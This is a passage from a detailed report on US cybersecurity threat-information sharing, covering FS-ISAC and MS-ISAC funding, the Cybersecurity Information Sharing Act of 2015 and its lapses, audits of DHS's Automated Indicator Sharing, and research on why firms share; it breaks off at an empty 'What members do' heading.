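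Banks have enemies in common. A criminal who builds a fake login page for one bank can change the logo and use it against another. According to FS-ISAC's *Year in Review 2025*, two reports on fraudulent North Korean IT workers helped one member identify someone who had applied for 12 technical jobs at the firm. Hospitals and water utilities also have common enemies, but many of their centers remained much smaller. One difference may be that banks notice attacks sooner, because a successful one often costs them money right away.

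People also say that banks don't compete on security. One member says in the review that "our peers become our consultants". That fits the models in which customers who hear of a break-in lose trust in the whole industry. But the center hides the sender's name by default, so its members evidently think a rival could use a report against them, or at least that being named would be embarrassing.

Regulators recommend membership, which helps a bank's security chief justify the fee to the board. The chief can also cite the bank's membership when examiners visit. This encourages banks to join more than it encourages them to contribute information, because a bank that only reads the alerts is still a member.

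In 2003 the center's top fee was 67 times the lowest paid one, so a few big banks could support services for many small ones. Large banks have reason to accept this, since they see more attacks, have more to protect and exchange payments with the small ones. Even so, the center lost $13.5 million from 2018 to 2021, with a loss every year, and at the end of 2020 it owed more than it owned. It recovered in 2022, when revenue rose by 42%. An organization with poorer members might not have survived those losses.

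Small members depend heavily on large ones. In a testimonial that FS-ISAC publishes, Farmers State Bank says the center saves it a lot of time reviewing other sources. A bank with one login and no security analysts is unlikely to discover much that Citigroup doesn't know. This dependence is a problem if the center needs reports from many kinds of institution, but not if the large banks mainly want safer partners, because a small bank then does its part by acting on the alerts.

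It is hard to judge how well the arrangement works because the center doesn't publish the most useful figures. Its 2025 review reports about 5,000 event visitors and 2,000 press articles, but not how many members contributed or how much money sharing saved them. The savings would be very hard to estimate, since nobody knows which attacks would have succeeded without sharing. A contribution rate is much easier to calculate, and the retail and hospitality industry's center, RH-ISAC (2026), reports that 59% of its members actively share intelligence.

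### A center that lost its funding

The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), which serves state and local governments, is a rough test of these explanations. Its members face many of the same criminals and hardly compete with one another. On September 30, 2025, it had 18,574 members, more than three times as many as FS-ISAC, but most of them had never had to pay.

The federal government had supported the MS-ISAC since 2005, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026), so members received alerts, help with incidents and security monitoring for free. In March 2025 the agency CISA announced a $10 million cut. The Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs the MS-ISAC, then spent more than $1 million a month of its own money to keep the services running. Federal funding ended on September 30, and the MS-ISAC began charging all members. Cybersecurity Dive reported a fee of $1,495 a year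 for members with budgets under $25 million. The Department of Homeland Security also prohibited local governments from using their federal cybersecurity grants to pay the fee, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Incident Response to Ransomware at a U.S. SLTT Hospital*.

Eight months later, Cybersecurity Dive found that membership had fallen to 5,618, a loss of about 70%. All 56 states and territories had belonged before the cut, and 23 remained. Washington left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there lost access. Kentucky decided membership wasn't worth the price. Some former members had probably made little use of the center when it was free, so the drop somewhat overstates the loss of protection. But a town that struggles to fund its water supply can find it hard to pay a fee that a bank would hardly notice.

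More than half of the remaining members don't pay for their own memberships. Fifteen states have bought memberships for all their local governments, which covers 2,895 of the 5,618 members. Only eleven states had done so in February 2026, according to StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model After Federal Funding Ends* (2026). The center also gives free or discounted membership to 254 of its smallest members. As in the banks' center, small members depend on larger organizations to pay, but here the payer is a state government that has to renew the expense in its budget. Connecticut has already said it might not be able to keep paying.

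The center still collects data from about 400,000 computers and other devices and nearly 1,100 network sensors, only slightly fewer than before. *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, published by the center's operator, the Center for Internet Security, calls the effect of the cuts on its intelligence "minimal overall". The operator has an interest in reassuring customers, but the claim is plausible because thousands of small members could leave without taking many sensors with them. The governments that left bear most of the harm, since they no longer receive the warnings.

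Senator Mark Warner has drafted a bill that would require the federal government to resume paying. Meanwhile, the operator has cut staff and automated some of their work. In September 2026, the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI to test whether AI can help state and local governments, including those with few staff, find and fix security weaknesses. Even if the AI helps, towns will still need someone to tell them what attackers are doing elsewhere.

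## The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, its protections and its lapses

A company that shares a report through an information-sharing center could be sued over it. In December 2015 Congress tried to remove that worry with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (CISA 2015), which sets out what companies may share about attacks and shields those that follow its rules from lawsuits, antitrust claims and some other consequences. Congress set the act to last ten years. It has lapsed twice since September 2025, and at the start of December 2026 it was due to expire again on December 11.

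### The debate before the act

By 2014 the Department of Justice (DOJ) had formally reviewed only one plan for sharing information about cyberattacks, the power industry's in 2000. Lawyers were still warning companies that exchanging information with competitors could raise antitrust problems. That April, the *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* explained how the DOJ and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would judge such exchanges. They would weigh the overall effect on competition, an approach known as the rule of reason. They would look at why the companies were sharing, what they shared, and whether it could help them raise prices or reduce output or quality. Baer, in *Assistant Attorney General Bill Baer Speaks at the Pen and Pad Briefing*, called the matter "an antitrust no-brainer", and the agencies expected trouble only if companies used security as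 a cover for something like fixing prices or dividing up markets.

Lawyers for companies were less satisfied. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) points out that the statement did not provide the liability protection or safe harbor that was a main reason companies had supported legislation. Braverman (2014), in *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, adds that it did not address liability under privacy laws. A company that inspects its network traffic for attacks may be reading people's communications, which the Wiretap Act and similar state laws restrict. So a bank could be fairly sure that the antitrust agencies would not take action against it for warning a competitor about a fraudulent email, but still be unsure whether it could legally disclose the email.

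The obvious remedy was a law that overrode the privacy statutes, which alarmed people who cared about them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the main concerns in 2015 were what personal information the program might collect and how the government might use it. An email that is evidence of an attack can also be private correspondence. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would automatically pass what it received to other agencies, including the Defense Department and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. If companies could hand over whole mailboxes, the government could get many private messages that it would otherwise have needed a court's permission to obtain.

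Supporters replied that the bill covered attackers' techniques and malicious software, not the sensitive information on victims' networks. The final act narrows what companies may share and why, and requires them to remove some personal information first. This only partly answered the critics, because companies have to remove only what they know to be personal when they share it, and the government may use what it receives to investigate some other crimes, such as identity theft and espionage. According to Lawfare, Congress added the ten-year limit because of these concerns.

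The record since then mostly favors the supporters. The Congressional Research Service says recent inspector general reviews have not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the act. But a company can comply with the act and still pass on personal details it failed to notice, so such details may have reached the government without any violation.

### What a company may share

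CISA 2015 covers two kinds of information, which it calls cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of these:

- suspicious probing of a system, such as traffic that tests it for weaknesses
- a way to get past a security control or exploit a vulnerability
- a vulnerability itself, or odd behavior that suggests one
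- a way to trick a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
- an attacker's remote control of infected machines
- the harm that an incident caused or could have caused, including what the attacker took
- any other feature of a threat, unless another law prohibits disclosing it

This definition is much broader than the usual meaning of an indicator, since it includes software flaws and descriptions of stolen files. DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) gives the example of an engineering company that tells similar companies what types of files an intruder took. Background can also count, such as a description of how a system normally runs, if others need it to understand how the attacker broke in. The act therefore covers much of an incident account, though probably not details that aren't needed to recognize the threat, such as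 which manager postponed an upgrade.

The threat must involve a possible unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a computer system or the data on it. Merely breaking a product's terms of service doesn't qualify. The act doesn't mention AI, and how far these definitions cover attacks on AI systems is disputed.

A defensive measure is something that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a firewall rule or a program that searches traffic for signs of an attack. The definition excludes anything that breaks into or substantially harms someone else's system without permission, so it would not have helped Rodney Joffe of the Conficker group, who had complained that the law stopped defenders from sending a cure to infected computers.

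A company may share either kind of information with another company, a sharing center, a state or local government, or a federal agency. The sharing must serve a "cybersecurity purpose", meaning to protect a system or its data from a threat or vulnerability. Sharing is voluntary, and a company that receives a warning has no duty to act on it. The act makes sharing safer for willing companies but does not directly address free-riding.

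Before sharing an indicator, the sender must also check for personal information that isn't directly related to the threat and remove any it finds, either by hand or with software. It must protect the indicators and defensive measures it holds from unauthorized access. A company that receives information must respect any lawful limits the sender has placed on it. A Traffic Light Protocol label could well count as such a limit. If it does, a recipient that forwards a report marked RED risks losing the act's protection as well as other companies' trust.

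### The protections

The act authorizes this sharing "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so conflicting federal and state laws don't apply. Mondaq's *CISA 2015 Congress Faces Sept 30 Deadline to Reauthorize Vital Cybersecurity Law* explains that this removed the threat of suits under the Wiretap Act and similar laws. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, a law firm's commentary, calls this wording critical to companies' confidence. The act also includes several narrower protections, some of which depend on who receives the information.

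| Protection | Another company or a sharing center | DHS, through its official channel | Another federal agency directly, such as the FBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides conflicting laws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liability protection | Yes | Yes | Only in two exceptions |
| Antitrust exemption | Yes | Doesn't arise | Doesn't arise |
| Public-records exemption | Only once a government has the information | Yes | Yes |
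| Keeps legal privilege and trade secrets | No specific protection | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on regulatory use | Only once a government has the information | Yes | Yes |

The act's liability protection requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing that followed the act's rules. It also covers companies that monitor their own systems for threats. To be protected when sharing information with the federal government, a company normally has to use the DHS channel, which accepts web forms, emails and automated submissions. As exceptions, a company can discuss an indicator with another agency after it has properly shared that indicator, and it can talk to its own federal regulator about a threat whether or not it has told DHS.

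The antitrust exemption covers companies that exchange indicators or defensive measures, or help each other prevent, investigate or contain an attack. A company can rely on the exemption in court against anyone who sues, which it could not do with the agencies' 2014 statement. Price fixing remains illegal, even if companies agree on the prices at a security meeting.

The 2015 act's public-records exemption applies to federal, state and local disclosure laws. A company's report is exempt without officials first deciding that it qualifies, a step the 2002 act on critical infrastructure information requires. The exemption addresses the fear of public-records requests that all five centers reported in GAO's 2003 review.

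Sharing with the federal government also doesn't waive legal privilege, so a bank can pass on a finding from an investigation its lawyers ran and still keep their analysis confidential in a later lawsuit. DHS and DOJ list no matching protection for a bank that gives the same material to another bank. Since companies in a sharing center mostly exchange information with each other, lawyers have good reason to withhold their own reports.

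Finally, governments can't use the shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement. Regulators may use it to inform new cybersecurity rules. They can also act on the same facts if they learn them elsewhere, for example from a report the company was legally required to file. Sharing under the act doesn't replace any such report.

The act gives liability and antitrust protection only to "private entities", but it counts a local government that runs a utility as one. A city's water department can therefore share a warning about its pumps with full protection. The city's tax office gets the other protections, including the public-records exemption, but not liability or antitrust protection.

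The act lets a company run defensive measures on its own systems, but without liability protection, as WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) notes. The Congressional Research Service's summary lists protective actions as covered by the liability protection, but the act's section on liability covers only monitoring and sharing. If a bank blocks an address that an attacker has abandoned and an innocent business now uses, that business could still sue. Customers whose records the attacker stole could also sue the bank for inadequate security, because the act's protection for warning others doesn't extend to such claims.

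### One email and one hard drive

Suppose the bank from the earlier example traces its infection to an email that 12 people in its payments department received. The attacker sent it from the hijacked account of an employee at one of the bank's suppliers, and mentioned that one recipient had just returned from medical leave to make the message more convincing.

The bank's analyst prepares a report for FS-ISAC. It includes the subject line, the attachment's file hash and the address of the attacker's server. It also includes the supplier's employee's full email address. That is personal information, but it is directly related to the threat, because a bank that instead blocked every message from the supplier would lose genuine invoices. The analyst replaces the 12 recipients' names with "payments staff" and writes only that the attacker used medical details as bait. (If the attacker had picked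 particular executives and other banks needed to know who they were, the analyst might have been able to name them.)

The bank is now protected for sharing with the center. If the center later passes the report to DHS improperly, only the center loses its protection. The bank can also send the report to DHS itself through a web form run by the agency CISA. The bank is still protected if the analyst's software missed a name hidden in the attachment and nobody at the bank knew about it.

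Now suppose the analyst sends another bank a copy of the infected computer's entire hard drive, including customers' loan applications and some personnel files. DHS and DOJ warn that a whole drive is unlikely to contain only indicators and defensive measures, so sharing it may fall outside the act. The same goes for network logs sent in bulk. If a customer sues under a privacy law, the bank probably can't use the act to get the case dismissed. Other rules may still allow the disclosure, but the bank would have to defend it without the act's protection. It could have avoided the problem by sharing only the malicious file and the attacker's address.

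The bank can lose part of the protection even if its report is clean. If the analyst emails the report to an acquaintance at the FBI before anyone has told DHS, the bank loses the protection against lawsuits but keeps the others, even if the FBI forwards the report to DHS immediately. If the bank had filled in the web form first, its later discussion of the same indicator with the FBI could have been protected too. The mistake may matter little because, as DHS and DOJ note, reporting a crime to the police rarely creates liability.

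The bank would also lose all the act's protections if it shared a real indicator for a purpose unrelated to protecting a computer, such as sending the hijacked email address to a credit bureau to lower the owner's credit score.

### Two lapses and a third deadline

The act expired on September 30, 2025, the day before a government shutdown began. Congress renewed it on November 12 in the bill that reopened the government, but only until January 30, 2026. It lapsed again the next day. A spending bill revived it on February 3 and extended it to September 30, and a stopgap bill in September moved the date to December 11. The first gap lasted six weeks and the second lasted three days, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The protections lapsed only for new activity, so companies didn't become liable for what they had already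 shared.

Few people in Congress oppose the act itself. The obstacle to a long-term renewal is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security Committee and won't support one without a free speech amendment. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes Paul as wanting to make it illegal for the government to restrict speech by "sending the FBI to Twitter headquarters" or threatening Facebook. Paul objects to how the agency CISA tried to influence what social media companies removed during the Biden administration, including posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied that this limited free speech.

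Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the act with the agency that shares its initials. The act has little to do with Paul's complaint, because it gives officials no power over social media posts and its definition of a threat excludes anything the First Amendment protects. Paul can still use a popular bill as leverage, and he says the amendment has been available for over two years.

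Peters has proposed two renewals through fiscal year 2035, one of which would also have protected companies retroactively for the first lapse. A House committee unanimously approved its own version in 2025. The full House hadn't voted on that bill by October 2026, but in July it added a ten-year extension to its version of the annual defense bill. The Senate's version has no such extension.

On November 1, 2026, 35 business groups, including the Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, wrote to the lawmakers negotiating the defense bill to try to get the extension into the final text. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports their argument that AI can now find and exploit flaws at machine speed, so defenders have to share information faster too. They wrote that this speed "depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015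 provides". The Trump administration's cyber officials also want a straightforward renewal. On November 20, GAO reported that experts favored renewing the act for the long term, but the standoff continued in late November, with less than three weeks left before the deadline.

### What the lapses did to sharing

Lawyers expected the first lapse to do serious damage. A week into the lapse, Goodwin's *CISA 2015 Lapses With Reauthorization Uncertain* (2025) warned that companies might share less. Even in May 2026, after both lapses, the Congressional Research Service wrote that without the act's authorizations, the exchange of threat information and the market for providing security services to other companies "may collapse".

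Nothing like that has happened so far. The agency CISA kept its automated feed of indicators running, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025) reported it would. According to Data Protection Report's *Update CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025), sharing continued during the first lapse, but companies had to reassess the risks. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share or from sharing more.

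Daniel wants Congress to renew the act, and a dramatic fall in sharing would have helped his case, so his view deserves some weight. But the alliance is probably one of the last places where a fall would show up, because its members are security companies that have to contribute to stay in. They also had the act's protection for all but about six and a half weeks of the year he was describing.

Errol Weiss, the security chief of the health industry's sharing center, saw more of an effect from the lapse. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing*, he lists it among several reasons for weaker exchange with the government, along with federal agencies' cuts to staff whom security professionals knew and trusted. The effects of the two are hard to separate, since the first lapse also coincided with a government shutdown. Daniel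 also noticed that the agency CISA was sending fewer alerts, which he blamed on smaller budgets and fewer staff.

These are impressions from people in the field, not counts of reports, but they fit the earlier example of two firms that exchange reports. Suppose the extra legal risk from a lapse raises the loss a firm takes by sharing a report from 4 to 5. If a partner notices withholding one time in ten, the weight a firm must put on the next round for sharing to be worthwhile rises from 0.87 to 0.91. Firms that swap indicators every day are above 0.99, so they would keep sharing. A firm with one serious break-in every five years is at about 0.59 and wouldn't share its account with or without a lapse. A lapse would stop firms between 0.87 and 0.91, along with any that have not yet joined an exchange and must first persuade their lawyers.

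So the legal protection probably matters less to established groups than the business groups' letter suggests. Sector centers and vetted groups worked for years without it, and members who trust each other don't expect to be sued by each other. A short lapse is also easier to ignore than a permanent one, especially if companies expect Congress to renew the act, so the lapses are very weak evidence of what would happen if it expired for good. A company setting up a new exchange may care more about the next few years than about the current week, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) points out that repeated short renewals make those years hard to plan for.

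### The council that DHS closed

Companies also lost a different kind of protection, for meetings with the government, when DHS ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2025. DHS had run CIPAC since 2006, and officials and companies could use it to privately discuss threats to things like power and water supplies.

CISA 2015 doesn't fully replace a forum like the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The act suits reports that someone can check and clean before sending. In a meeting about how an attack might spread from power companies to hospitals, executives may discuss their own weaknesses, suppliers and plans, and it is much harder to tell whether each remark counts as an indicator or a defensive measure. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*,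 CIPAC gave participants liability protections that let them discuss incidents as a group without fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble.

In mid-2026 DHS created a successor, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes four types of council: those that represent a single sector, those that deal with threats to several sectors, those that deal with threats to one region, and those for industries that don't fit the traditional sectors.

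The new framework brings the two sides back together, but Health-ISAC reports that the framework's founding notice leaves out CIPAC's liability protections, the feature companies had valued most. Weiss said the government still had to address the legal risks that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents. He represents companies that would benefit from the protection, and the CISA 2015 lapses suggest that some would talk without it. But the lapses mostly tested whether companies would keep sending technical warnings they were used to sending. Executives have more to lose when they describe their companies' weaknesses to competitors and officials. ANCHOR-CI's first term lasts two years, and the secretary can extend it.

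## Government-run sharing and what auditors found

A company that wants the full protection of CISA 2015 when it warns the government normally has to go through the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). When the act passed, DHS already had an operations center for this kind of work, the National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center, which it had opened in October 2009. The center combined the national response team, US-CERT, with the federal office that worked with telephone companies. It coordinated the response to serious attacks and later became part of the agency CISA.

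The center also became the hub of Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), according to the Department of Homeland Security's *AIS Privacy Impact Assessment*. AIS, which has run since March 2016, is a free service that lets companies and governments exchange indicators by computer.

### How an indicator travels through AIS

To send indicators, an organization signs two agreements and spends about $200 on a digital certificate that identifies it to the agency's server. It also needs software that supports STIX, the format the banks' center uses, and TAXII, a standard method for sending STIX data between computers.

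Suppose the bank from the earlier example uses AIS to report its fraudulent email. In STIX, the report is a set of linked objects, such as one for the attachment's file hash, one for the attacker's server and one for the hijacked email account. According to the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Final Procedures Related to the Receipt of Cyber Threat Indicators* (2021), software then rejects any object that breaks the format rules or depends on a rejected object. The rest go to a privacy filter, which looks for patterns that suggest personal information.

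The hash and the server's address should pass the filter and go out immediately. The filter would probably flag the hijacked email address, and AIS would then hold that object and any objects that refer to it until a person reviewed them. The reviewer would release the email address because it is directly related to the threat. If the bank accidentally left in the name of an employee who received the email, the reviewer would issue a new version without it.

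AIS hides a sender's name unless the sender agrees to reveal it. According to CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2021), each anonymous sender keeps the same pseudonym, so recipients can learn over time whether that sender is reliable. CISA also scores indicators by how well other sources support them.

The sender's Traffic Light Protocol label determines who gets the report. Everyone in AIS receives a company's GREEN indicators, but only federal agencies receive its AMBER ones, so a company that chooses AMBER out of caution warns the government but not other companies.

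AIS was built mainly for indicators. As of late 2021 it didn't accept the STIX object for incidents, so a bank couldn't use the standard format to send AIS a structured account of a break-in at the bank. Participants don't have to contribute anything, so AIS does nothing to prevent free-riding.

### Who supplied the indicators

CISA 2015 required inspectors general, who audit federal departments from within, to review sharing under the act every two years. The table's figures come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), which covers 2023 and 2024.

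| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

AIS was growing, but the DHS Office of Inspector General (2020) found that the quality of the shared information was improving slowly. It blamed this partly on how few participants shared anything, and it urged the agency to get more of them to share and to hire staff for training and outreach.

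About half the participants dropped out in 2021, but the number of indicators fell by only 18%. Few dropped out in 2022, yet the number of indicators fell by 92%. Nearly all of that drop occurred because one federal agency, which the inspector general didn't name, stopped supplying about nine million indicators. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues* reports that the agency had "unspecified security concerns" about moving information from its own system to AIS.

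The inspector general also criticized CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors. That may be why few new participants joined, but it hardly explains why half the existing ones left in one year.

The recovery in 2024 also depended on one participant, a cybersecurity platform that joined that March and began passing on indicators from its customers. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one, or about 4.4 million in each. These were probably mostly the same indicators, counted twice. Without the platform's indicators, the total for 2024 would have been about 1.5 million, less than in 2017.

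AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants in 2024. The banks' center takes in about $10,000 per member. The comparison is a little unfair to AIS, because some of its participants are sharing centers and security companies that can pass indicators on to many others. Nobody can tell from the participant count how many organizations AIS ultimately reaches, or how many participants contribute. For 2023 and 2024, agency officials named only four federal contributors: the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy, the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center, and Customs and Border Protection.

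### Too little context

Many recipients could make little use of the information they received. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system under 2015 cyber* quotes the inspector general's finding that, in 2019 and 2020, the information "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". MeriTalk's *CISA Must Improve Cyber Threat Data Sharing, DHS OIG Says* reports that CISA needed to provide more context.

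The agency added its scores in March 2022 partly to deal with this. Officials later told the inspector general that participants could cope with the volume but had trouble finding the indicators relevant to their industry. Some firewalls can hold only so many blocked addresses, so a water utility that fills its list with threats to banks may have no room for those that target its pumps. Some federal agencies held back because they preferred to share only with other agencies, and some because they thought they had nothing new to offer.

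GAO heard similar complaints about federal sharing in general. For its September 2023 report, also called *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, it interviewed 14 federal agencies and seven other bodies, including the electricity industry's sharing center, and asked open-ended questions about what made sharing harder.

| Obstacle | Federal agencies (of 14) | Other bodies (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on sharing classified or sensitive information | 9 | 4 |
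| Limited funding and resources | 8 | 5 |
| Late sharing | 7 | 3 |
| Limited voluntary sharing by companies | 9 | 0 |
| Information too vague to act on | 5 | 4 |
| Limited relationships | 6 | 2 |

Nine agencies, all of them federal, complained that companies volunteered too little information. CISA, for example, received very few reports through its incident reporting system. But companies had reason to doubt that the government would give them anything useful in return. In March 2022, the FBI warned about fraudulent emails sent to election officials the previous October. By then, the warning could teach officials about the method but was probably useless for blocking the attackers' pages.

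The agency has since stopped sharing classified indicators. It sent 2,315 to a small number of infrastructure companies in 2023 and none in 2024, having decided that the results didn't justify the technology and staff required. It still granted 396 security clearances to people in the private sector in 2024, more than in 2023.

### What the auditors could measure

In its 2025 report, the inspector general examined 34 unclassified indicators and found that the agency had shared all of them promptly and adequately. It also asked 135 participants for their views. Only ten replied, all from the private sector, and those it interviewed called AIS useful. Organizations that like a service are probably more willing to answer questions about it, so this is weak evidence of general satisfaction.

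None of this shows how many attacks AIS prevented, which is as hard to estimate as the banks' savings from sharing. A more practical measure would be how often an AIS indicator matched suspicious traffic that a participant's other defenses had missed. In 2023, GAO recommended that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, choose ways to measure the results of its plans for sharing. The office agreed with GAO's finding but disagreed with the recommendation.

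Without such measures, people can draw very different conclusions about the same program. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concludes that CISA 2015 has "positively contributed" to sharing. It says companies had no readily available way to share before the act, which is hard to reconcile with the sector centers that had existed since 1999. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that AIS has clearly been failing since 2022 and never increased sharing. The participant figures support much of that criticism. But the act also protects companies that share directly with one another, and AIS figures don't measure that sharing.

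### JCDC and a British alternative

In August 2021, the agency CISA launched the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), in which officials and companies plan and coordinate defenses. That December, its federal members collected and distributed indicators of attacks that exploited Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used software library that let attackers take full control of a system. JCDC later published a playbook for AI incidents.

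Log4Shell suited a body like JCDC because the flaw affected many industries at once. GAO's 2023 report describes what JCDC did but doesn't assess whether its members responded better than they would have alone. GAO also found that the Defense Department ran two similar centers and the Department of Energy was testing another. With so many centers, a company could easily be unsure where to take a problem. GAO recommended that the agency assess whether the government had the right mix of general and industry-specific methods, and DHS agreed.

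Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, opened in 2016, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. It cannot fine companies, but the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, can. In a 2023 agreement between the two, the center promised not to pass on what a company tells it in confidence without first seeking the company's consent. A company can therefore ask the center for help with a break-in without automatically alerting the regulator, although the company may still be legally required to report the break-in.

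In the US, voluntary sharing is becoming less separate from regulation. A 2022 law directs the agency CISA to write a rule requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, so the agency that asks for voluntary reports will also enforce compulsory ones. The British center has a platform where companies can share threat information, but there is much less public evidence about it than about AIS, so it is hard to say whether keeping the regulator out has led companies to share more.

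### A smaller agency

CISA lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. American Banker's *US cybersecurity progress is 'slipping,' report warns* reported that CISA kept some functions going during that fall's government shutdown but was hindered by severe staff cuts. The White House has sought deeper cuts to CISA's budget, and Roll Call describes a continuing fight with Congress over the money.

Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance noticed a drop in the agency's alerts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has also cut back, and now adds details to only some public records of software flaws, fewer than before. Daniel attributes both changes to a lack of money and staff. This is one person's account, but it is plausible, because people have to write alerts and research flaws.

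AIS can keep passing on indicators with fewer people, but someone still has to review flagged information and recruit participants. The agency didn't have enough staff for outreach even in 2020. In 2025 it told the inspector general that it had no immediate plans to close AIS and promised to evaluate the service's costs and benefits by June 2026.

The government has meanwhile given some of its work with companies to a new task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", which President Trump announced on October 4, 2026. It is meant to coordinate federal dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA had no visible role in the project.

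In GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), several experts still name insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders who use AI. GAO lists better threat sharing as one of 16 options for policymakers, not as a recommendation.

Two attacks described in the same report suggest that more indicators alone wouldn't be enough. In February 2026 an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into devices that lacked basic protections. The owners mostly needed stronger passwords and two-factor authentication, which security staff had been recommending for years. In June, investigators reported that attackers had used AI agents to test malicious software against security products and find ways around them. If attackers can keep changing their software this way, file hashes will go out of date even faster.

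## Why firms share or withhold, and whether shared data helps

Few AIS participants answered the auditors' questions. Researchers have learned more by interviewing people who work with threat information and by measuring the information. The interview studies are few and small. The measurements are much more solid, but they mostly cover public and paid sources because sector centers keep their channels private.

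### Interviews and surveys

Geras and Schreck (2024), in *The "Big Beast to Tackle"*, interviewed 25 specialists from several countries in the summer of 2022, all of whom had more than five years' experience and belonged to sharing groups. Many experienced organizations had no formal way of checking the quality of the information they received, which Geras and Schreck had not expected. Their staff relied on the sender's reputation or their own gut feeling.

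For *A different cup of TI?* (2020), Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues interviewed 14 people whose organizations buy threat intelligence, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan. Nine of the 14 also got information from sharing groups. All of them valued context that helped them understand an alert, and only three mentioned price. The head of threat intelligence at an oil and gas company said its industry's own network often had information before paid providers did. Bank staff were less impressed with what their peers sent. They said some write-ups were short because the sender had little time, and one trusted community emailed so often that they tended to ignore it.

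Larger surveys provide less information about sharing. Bouwman and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 1,908 IT and security professionals in North America and the UK, in which 44% said their organizations mainly bought their threat intelligence. TechTarget reports a 2019 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which 85% of companies considered threat intelligence important but only 41% used it effectively to reduce risk.

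The answers also depend on who is surveyed. In a 2019 survey by SANS, a security training organization, respondents valued indicators more than descriptions of attackers' techniques. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that found the opposite. SANS attributed its result to its respondents, most of whom were analysts who deal with alerts all day and want technical details to go with them.

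*A SoK for SoCs* (September 2026) reports that the literature still doesn't record where practitioners have the most difficulty producing and sharing intelligence. It asked 18 practitioners at five organizations multiple-choice questions about this, but that sample is too small to settle the matter.

These studies are also biased because nearly everyone in them already shares or buys threat information. Geras and Schreck recruited most of their experts through one author's professional contacts, and *A SoK for SoCs* surveyed people who routinely share. Neither sample would include a company whose lawyers wouldn't let it join a sharing group, or one that left because it got nothing useful. The studies are therefore better evidence of why people stay in sharing groups than of why others stay out. They probably understate legal worries, since members have already overcome them.

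### What members do

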